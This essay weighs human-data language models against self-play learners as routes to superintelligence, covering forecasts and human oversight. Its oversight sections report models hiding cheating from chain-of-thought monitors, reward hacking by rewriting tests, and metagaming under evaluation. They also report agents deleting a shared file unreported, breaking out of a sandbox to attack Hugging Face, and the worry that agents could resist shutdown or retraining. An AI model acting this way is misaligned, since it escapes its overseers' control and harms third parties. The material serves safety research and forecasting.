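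Their explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers, and it carries those preferences over to problems that resemble the training problems. In a simplified version with one training problem and two strategies,

new odds = old odds × (change in odds during training)^similarity

Suppose a model is equally likely to approach a new problem with algebra or by checking every case. RL on another problem, where algebra works, multiplies the odds of choosing algebra there by nine. If the similarity between the two problems is 0.5, the odds on the new problem are multiplied by √9, or three, and the model chooses algebra 75 per cent of the time. If only checking every case works on the new problem, the model's success rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Whether training helps on other tasks therefore depends on which strategies they need, which can't be inferred from a higher score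 in mathematics.

How well training transfers also depends on its subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum accuracies that should hold with high probability when a model moves between mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject, while skill at database queries was the most isolated. A program can check the answers in all four subjects, so the study does not test transfer to work without a verifier.

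Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tasks, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that there was proof of some generalisation, but also "fundamental limitations". More than half of Scale's training work then involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale has a commercial interest in the view that generalisation is limited, since developers need to buy more tasks if skills don't carry over from one task to another. But the experiments by Yin, Cheng and their colleagues support that view, at least for models far smaller than the leading ones.

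Developers can train one model on both mathematics and conversation. When Yin and colleagues used a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for conversation in the same run, the model scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 76.3 on Arena-Hard, close to the best result on each. The reward model first had to learn from human preferences, so training again relied on human judgement for work that no program could check. Reward models are also easier to exploit than verifiers, as DeepSeek found when it trained R1.

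## What each route implies for timelines and forecasts

Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks to other work also matters for forecasts, because the clearest trends in AI come from checkable tasks. These trends all describe systems that began with human data. A forecaster who expects such systems to lead to superintelligence can extrapolate the trends and argue about the rate of progress. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to come from a system that learns from scratch has almost no trend to extrapolate and must reason from a few past cases.

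### The trends that forecasters extend

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast since early 2026, but it is hard to predict from the loss when models will gain a particular ability. Benchmark scores are little better for forecasting, since models soon reach the top of each test. METR's time horizons are easier to interpret because they measure tasks by how long people take to do them.

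METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rate *p*:

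p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the task's length, *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the agent usually works for several times less than that length of time. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and may take an experienced employee less.

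By May 2026, the tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer tasks. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

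The trend has been slower in the past. In August 2025, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 210 days historically. Extending each rate from 27 hours in November 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
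| 110 days (METR's latest figure) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 135 days (the 2025 rate) | November 2027 | March 2029 |
| 210 days (the historical rate) | May 2028 | June 2030 |

Neither milestone is superintelligence. A model that reached the second would complete about half of the software projects that take a skilled newcomer a year.

Errors in the horizons matter less than errors in the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At METR's latest rate, that would shift forecast dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time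 too.

Equal proportional increases in task length also do not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time can stay steady for several years even if the underlying pace of progress changes.

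The trend is hard to forecast, even for people who follow it closely. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then judged the prediction much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although METR measured it on different tasks.

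### Whether the trend describes real work

These trends would be misleading if they described only tasks that RL trains well. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI progress. It found one in three of them, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

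Results from actual workplaces support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80 per cent reliability, were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

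A constant gap of that size would delay the dates by about a year and a half at METR's latest rate, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would be more serious because real work would then be following a slower trend. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes how this could continue if AI became extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap persisted between those environments and reality. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent.

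### Forecasting without a trend

Outside games, self-play from scratch has no comparable record. The closest is the power law in the self-play pretraining experiment of 2026, which covers only very small networks and measures prediction, not useful work. A forecast for this route therefore has to multiply a guess at the chance that the method works outside games by a guess at the chance that, if it does, it will work by a given date. Guesses of 10 per cent and 50 per cent, for example, give 5 per cent, but neither guess can be checked against existing data.

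Progress on this route could also be invisible until late. If a discovery requires 100 correct steps in a row, a system that improves from 80 to 90 per cent reliability per step still has only about a one in 38,000 chance of making it. At 99 per cent reliability, the chance is 37 per cent. An observer who counts discoveries would see nothing for most of the system's development and then a sudden success, even if the reliability of each step rose smoothly. The developers could anticipate this by measuring single steps, but outsiders would have to rely on what the developers publish.

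AlphaGo Zero's training time is a poor guide to how long self-play would take to produce superintelligent AI. Its first run lasted three days because DeepMind had enough chips to generate millions of games in that time. With a tenth of the chips, it would have lasted about a month. The three days also exclude the years researchers spent developing the method. A system that needs a simulated world, or experiments on real materials, would take longer for each attempt than AlphaGo Zero took to play a game of Go.

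### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Before AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly surpass the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies, which would stop any one project from getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence against this view. It was stronger than earlier versions even though it used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. A single laboratory had built it from a simple design, without buying expertise from outside suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious threat to professionals to playing far better than all of them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky argued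 that if this could happen without self-improvement, fast gains in AI were more likely than Hanson thought.

Hanson replied that the question was how quickly one system could outgrow the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most real problems, he said, required complicated combinations of such tools. He had already argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

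Yudkowsky has turned out to be closer to the truth on architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised systems. General models have since overtaken specialised theorem provers too, and an estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

Hanson better predicted what AlphaGo Zero itself would lead to. Its method has not produced a general system, and the general systems that did appear needed trillions of tokens of accumulated human knowledge. Much as Hanson expected, companies now specialise in supplying training tasks or in adapting models that others have pretrained. No laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic each settled famous open problems in the autumn of 2026. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that even large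 increases in RL had sped up progress somewhat but had not produced very large jumps.

Yudkowsky suggested, on Hanson's behalf, a way to keep expecting slow progress. One could assume that the world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for a very fast AI, and that AI can't quickly absorb what people have already learned. The second assumption is wrong for written knowledge, since language models absorb much of it in a single training run. The first still holds for facts that nobody has measured, and it matters most for a system that starts from scratch.

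AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view. It also suggests the automation of American jobs over time as a possible measure of AI progress.

### How data and new methods could change the pace

*From AGI to ASI* considers four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, which are more scaling, a change of paradigm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that only scaling has past data that forecasters can fit a model to. They multiply yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending on it and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth in "effective compute" each year. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase.

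A shortage of data could weaken this trend by making each increase in computing power less useful. In the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the penalty for limited data is 0.086 at 14 trillion tokens and falls to 0.036 if a model uses the entire estimated stock of human text, 300 trillion tokens. After that, repeating the text can lower the penalty only slightly. Genewein and colleagues expect the shortage to slow progress more than stop it, because models can use computing power to improve on their first answers and then train on the results, as AlphaZero trained on the results of its own search. A forecaster who accepts this should extend the trend but expect more of the progress to come from data that models generate themselves.

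A change of paradigm could move a forecast earlier or later. A new method might need far less data, or it might take years to reach the level of existing systems. Genewein and colleagues think such changes are nearly impossible to predict, and expect researchers to pursue them harder if the current approach stops improving. One of their examples is pretraining based on RL, which is close to what Ineffable plans.

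Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observations. Like Silver and Sutton, they doubt that a model trained only on the science of an earlier age could have reached modern physics. If the barrier is real, human-data systems could still surpass people by working faster and in greater numbers, but new science would have to wait for experiments. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't test this hypothesis, because a proof requires no observations of the physical world. A forecaster might therefore expect superhuman mathematics and software well before superhuman physics or biology.

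### A dated example: Ineffable's first results

Outsiders have little information about Ineffable's progress, and the wide range of dates in FutureSearch's forecast reflects this. As of 26 November 2026, FutureSearch expected the company's first paper, benchmark result or demonstration around 15 November 2027. It gave a 10 per cent chance of one by April 2027, 75 per cent by August 2028 and 90 per cent by September 2029.

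The central date rests mainly on Silver's prediction of strong evidence within a year and on the company's computing power, much of which was only coming online in late 2026. The long tail comes from comparing Ineffable with other new laboratories. Thinking Machines launched a product about eight months after its founding, while Safe Superintelligence had published nothing technical more than two years after it was funded. FutureSearch also gives only a 5 per cent chance that Ineffable's first headline result will be in software and a 2 per cent chance that it will be in robotics, because the founders have left code to other companies and want extensive evidence from simulation before they use physical machines.

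These are forecasts of a publication, and a minor preprint would count. To illustrate how a result should affect confidence in the method itself, suppose a forecaster gives it a 10 per cent chance of working. In this invented example, the chance of a recognisable discovery by the end of 2027 is 40 per cent if the method works, and the chance of a result that looks like one is 2 per cent if it doesn't. Seeing such a result would raise the forecaster's estimate from 10 to 69 per cent, while seeing none would lower it only to 6 per cent. The asymmetry holds whenever success would probably take longer than the period in question. A year without results should therefore hardly change a forecast for this route, but an independently confirmed discovery should change it a great deal.

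### AI that helps to invent the training methods

The two routes are already merging. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include RL on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Systems built on human data are also learning more from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

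Such systems also help researchers develop new methods, including ones for learning from experience. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot with one well-defined task, and it tested one AI model against another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

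In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the contributions multiply, AI's contribution to a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

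Less than three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

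The agreement among those methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on the same METR estimate or on other figures from Anthropic. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find an improvement as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the method, used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain, respectively. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and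 they already knew of the method.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose writing and running code takes 55 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project then takes about 50 per cent of the original time (45 + 5.5), so research goes about twice as fast even though people still supply every idea. Further acceleration would be limited, because even instant coding would leave the other 45 per cent. If AI could also supply the ideas, the main remaining limits would be the time and computing power that experiments need. Epoch AI's test suggests that AI could not yet do this as of October, though it covers only one invention.

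A system trained on human data might therefore work out how to build one that learns from scratch, so it is a mistake to forecast the two routes independently. Rapid progress in learning from human data would bring learning from scratch closer, and might also make it unnecessary.

### What should change a forecast

Evidence that AI can invent training methods should change forecasts the most, because it affects both routes. Forecasters expect better scores on tasks like those that developers already train on, so such scores should change forecasts the least.

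| What to watch | Forecasts should move earlier if | Forecasts should move later if |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | It keeps falling at the 2026 rate for another year or more | It flattens again once OpenAI has finished catching up |
| Time horizons | Horizons on companies' own work grow as fast as METR's | The gap between the two keeps widening |
| Judgement | Researchers begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful | Models improve mainly where a program can check the answer |
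| New training methods | Models match human inventions they have never seen | Stronger models still achieve only a small part of the gain |
| Pace of research | Public evidence confirms METR's estimate at several companies | The speed-up fades as experiments become the bottleneck |
| Learning from scratch | A system makes a confirmed discovery outside games, or the self-play power law holds for much larger networks | Systems with ample computing power succeed only in games and simulators for several years |

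## What each route implies for human oversight

Whichever route leads to superintelligence, people will want to understand the system, test it, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. A model trained first on human text has a good deal in common with the people who oversee it, because it can reason in words and has been exposed to human norms throughout its training. A system trained through self-play from random weights would have neither advantage unless its designers provided it in another way.

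### Why people can read a model's reasoning

An automated monitor can read a reasoning model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, often before the model does any harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for AI safety, but an imperfect and fragile one. The 41 authors, including Pachocki, come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

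Monitoring works partly because of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token. Suppose a network has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem needs 5,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model needs 84 passes, so it has to write at least 83 tokens along the way.

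This argument shows only that the model must write something, and it could write in a private code. In practice people can usually read the notes because pretraining taught the model to use words roughly as people do, so this safety advantage comes from human data.

Human oversight also depends on how developers use reward. If the reward depends only on the final result, training doesn't directly punish a model for writing down a bad intention, and models often do so. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning during programming tasks. It could effectively detect reward hacking, and reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. The result is encouraging for oversight of superhuman systems because GPT-4o is weaker than o3-mini.

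The written reasoning is still an incomplete record, because a model can do short calculations inside the network without writing them down. Harmless-looking reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model's intentions are harmless. Korbak and colleagues expect the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, to require long planning that the model would have to write down. But they add that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. Monitors will also have less to read as models learn to do more without writing.

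### When training penalises the reasoning

Penalising a model for planning to cheat encourages both honest work and cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's researchers found that adding a monitor's verdict to the reward at first produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with enough of this training, models learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz takes this result as a reason never to train on the evidence used to detect misbehaviour.

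Google later made this mistake in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, when it accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

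If actual cheating rose in proportion to the signs of it, 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end. The cases the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a slight improvement even though the model was cheating more.

Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. The model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty, rather than RL alone, made the model stop mentioning cheating, at least in one small run.

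Avoiding the mistake is hard. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes, and this was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood worries that these errors will become more likely as people delegate more development work to AI.

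Developers who train a model only on its final answers can still change its reasoning. In small experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated in a certain way. The models then stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning too. One likely cause is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so behaviour learned in one can spread to the other.

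Developers may instead be able to make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training objective that did this for several models, including some whose reasoning had already become less informative. The paper leaves open whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that actively tried to evade the monitor. It distinguishes reasoning that omits the relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form nobody can understand, and from clear reasoning that the monitor misreads. Omission is the most serious because a better monitor cannot recover missing information.

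A change of architecture could remove the opportunity to read a model's reasoning. Researchers have built models that reason by passing lists of numbers back through the network instead of writing words. Such a model could do the 5,000-step calculation without producing any steps a person could read, even if it had learned from human text.

### Recovering ideas from AlphaZero

A system trained from scratch would not think in human language. The best evidence about what people could still learn from such a system comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that were new to human players.

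Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with its choice of plans. They kept patterns that another network could learn from example positions and that did not seem to be present in human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating the ideas behind these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters became better at solving other positions based on the same ideas. AlphaZero therefore seems to have knowledge that people lacked but can learn.

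Recovering these ideas required a research team with full access to the network and some of the best players in the world. It also helped that AlphaZero and the grandmasters used the same board and rules, so the researchers could present an idea as a position and a sequence of moves without putting it into words. If a system developed its own concepts in an artificial world, researchers might have no similarly convenient way to show them to people.

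The study's goal was also easier than what oversight requires. A grandmaster benefits from learning one new idea even if many others remain hidden, but someone checking a system for dangerous plans has to worry about the ones they haven't found. The grandmasters' improvement shows that they learned something useful from AlphaZero, but it doesn't show that they could predict its next move.

A superlearner could learn English later, but it would use English to communicate, not to reason. If people rewarded it for explaining itself, it would learn to give the explanations they rewarded, whether or not those matched its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about older language models, whose displayed reasoning was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output.

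### Testing a system that is better than its testers

People can also judge a system by what it does, without understanding how it works. This can miss serious weaknesses even in Go, where every game has a clear winner and superhuman programs have played millions of games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. It won more than 97 per cent of their games.

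Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by steering games into unusual positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out.

KataGo had not learned to defend against the attack because the copies of itself it trained against rarely played that way. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the weakness for the same reason. Suppose a fatal position arises by chance in one game in a million. A tester who watches 10,000 ordinary games has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but an opponent who knows how to produce it can win almost every time.

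Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on positions typical of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea. Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem, because the rules are exact and generating more training games requires only computation.

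Learning from human data doesn't prevent this kind of failure either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 AI models. They succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent. For the most resistant model, the success rate was only 0.3 per cent. If attempts were independent, even that rate would give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

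Language makes some tests easier, since a tester can describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do, but the answers aren't reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) examined cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models. CyberScoop reports that models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and that when users challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), says that reading the models' reasoning did not expose all the cheating.

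A model trained on text about AI testing may also recognise a test. OpenAI researchers report an increase in what they call metagaming, where a model reasons about how people might be grading or watching it, beyond what the task itself describes. They don't regard this as harmful in itself, but a model would need to do it to evade its monitors. They also warn that metagaming may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

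### What human data and reward do to a system's goals

Understanding and testing a system would matter less if people could be sure that it had the right goals. In pretraining, a model learns how people explain, apologise, keep promises and object to cruelty, but also how they flatter, lie and cover up mistakes. A base model can continue a passage by an honest writer or a dishonest one, so later training has to make honest characters more likely.

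Training an agent on a reward encourages whatever behavior scores well. If developers reward an agent when its code passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Both behaviors earn the full reward, so the developers can't tell from the reward alone which one the agent learned.

Silver and Sutton think people can deal with this by letting users' feedback adjust the reward, as in the fitness example. They suggest this feedback could identify and correct any misalignment between the agent and its user.

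Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on the safety of this kind of agent, strongly disagrees. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he accepts that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn by RL, but he thinks the plan would produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates when it benefits from doing so and has no concern for the people it works with.

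One difficulty is that measurements are easy to fake. If the reward counts the steps on a wearable tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Under the earlier reward of one point per extra thousand steps, a shaker that registers two steps a second would earn the agent about 173 points a day, compared with one point for a lunchtime walk. Giving more weight to sleep wouldn't help, since the agent would still get the 173 points. A more powerful agent might also force the user to exercise, or drug them to make them sleep longer.

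Users would complain about the paint shaker, and the reward network could then learn to discount it. Feedback can correct failures that people notice and survive. It is less useful against an agent that learns to keep its users satisfied while hiding what they would object to. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal of their design, so an agent that deceived users into giving good feedback would score well on it.

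A correct reward might not be enough either. An agent that plans ahead has to choose before it receives the reward, so it relies on a learned estimate of how good each plan will be, much as AlphaGo Zero relied on its value estimates. The estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they judge the plan by their present values, even though the drug would reward the brain strongly. An AI agent might similarly reject a change to its goals that its designers wanted to make. If it escapes their control or edits its own reward, it is too late to correct its estimate.

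Developers currently handle such problems by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems. It would fail once an agent became good enough at planning to foresee that people might shut it down or retrain it. An agent with the wrong goals would then treat their intervention as an obstacle, and might behave well until they could no longer stop it.

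### Why imitation might help

Byrnes thinks language models are less prone to this than agents trained from scratch, because pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. Training on text in which people apologise makes a model more likely to produce an apology in the same context. An RL agent that watches someone apologise learns only that people do this and what happens next. Byrnes compares the agent to a person who sees a man queuing for ice cream. That person learns where to get ice cream, but won't join the queue unless they already want some.

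By this argument, a language model's friendly behaviour is some evidence of a friendly disposition, because the model has inherited human habits. The same behaviour from an agent trained entirely by reward would be much weaker evidence, because a selfish agent would also be friendly when friendliness earned reward. People have social instincts that make them care about others, but nobody knows how to write those instincts as a reward function. Byrnes is working on the problem but doesn't claim to have solved it.

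Human language also gives developers a means of control, because a system without it could not understand written instructions. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* warns that problems with reward will become serious again if future systems take their goals from code instead of natural language. Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026) offers some evidence that instructions can help. It tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with a range of instructions. An explicit list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after receiving a warning.

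Silver and Sutton's proposal could use this advantage by making a language model the reward network, which could interpret "improve my fitness" roughly as the user meant it. The network would still be open to manipulation, as reward models are today, but it would be harder to exploit than a step counter. This would bring human data back into the superlearner's training through the reward, so the design would poorly suit a company that wants to use no human data.

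### Silver's case for watching agents in simulation

Silver's main public answer to safety worries is that simulation lets people study an agent before it acts in the real world. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an interview about Ineffable, he says developers will be able to watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent beings: "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from this."

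In simulation, developers can give an agent the chance to betray a weaker partner without putting anyone at risk. They can also repeat the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. If the agent betrays its partner, the developers can stop before building anything more powerful. An agent that has never read about AI safety might also be less likely than a language model to recognise a test.

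Good behaviour in simulation would be harder to interpret. Byrnes's argument predicts that a capable agent would behave well whenever this served its goals, so a long record of cooperation could come from a kind agent or from one that would stop cooperating once that served its goals better. KataGo's record looked excellent before anyone searched for its weaknesses. An agent that had learned to be considerate towards simulated creatures might also not be considerate towards people, who would look and behave differently from anything in its training.

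In the interview, Silver was answering a general question about safety, not Byrnes's criticism. Ineffable could design tests more demanding than simple observation, such as training a second agent to tempt or provoke the first. AlphaStar's exploiter agents similarly searched for flaws in its main agents. Such tests would find more problems, but the Go results suggest they would not find all of them.

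### How often language models cheat

Systems that begin with human data also hack their rewards. Gray Swan measures this by giving AI agents ordinary tasks that they can complete by cheating. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

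| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, although all these models come from the same broad recipe of pretraining followed by RL. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between models may be noise, but uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Developers who follow this recipe therefore still have a great deal of influence over how often their models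 cheat.

The rates also depend on the test, so a low score on Gray Swan's test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models tried to cheat somewhat more often than Anthropic's. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. These results don't conflict with Gray Swan's, because AISI tested older models on different work.

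Cheating makes other tests less trustworthy. In Kouremetis's study, models given no warning passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have greatly overestimated their abilities.

Pursuing a score can also do harm outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Learning from human text did not stop these agents from pursuing a score at other people's expense.

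### Does more RL wear away the advantages of human data?

Many safety researchers fear that the advantages of human data will fade as developers add more RL. Korbak and colleagues explain why models' reasoning might become less readable. Before reasoning models, developers followed pretraining with RL based on human preferences, so people had produced or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. RL that rewards only correct results puts much less pressure on a model to keep its reasoning readable.

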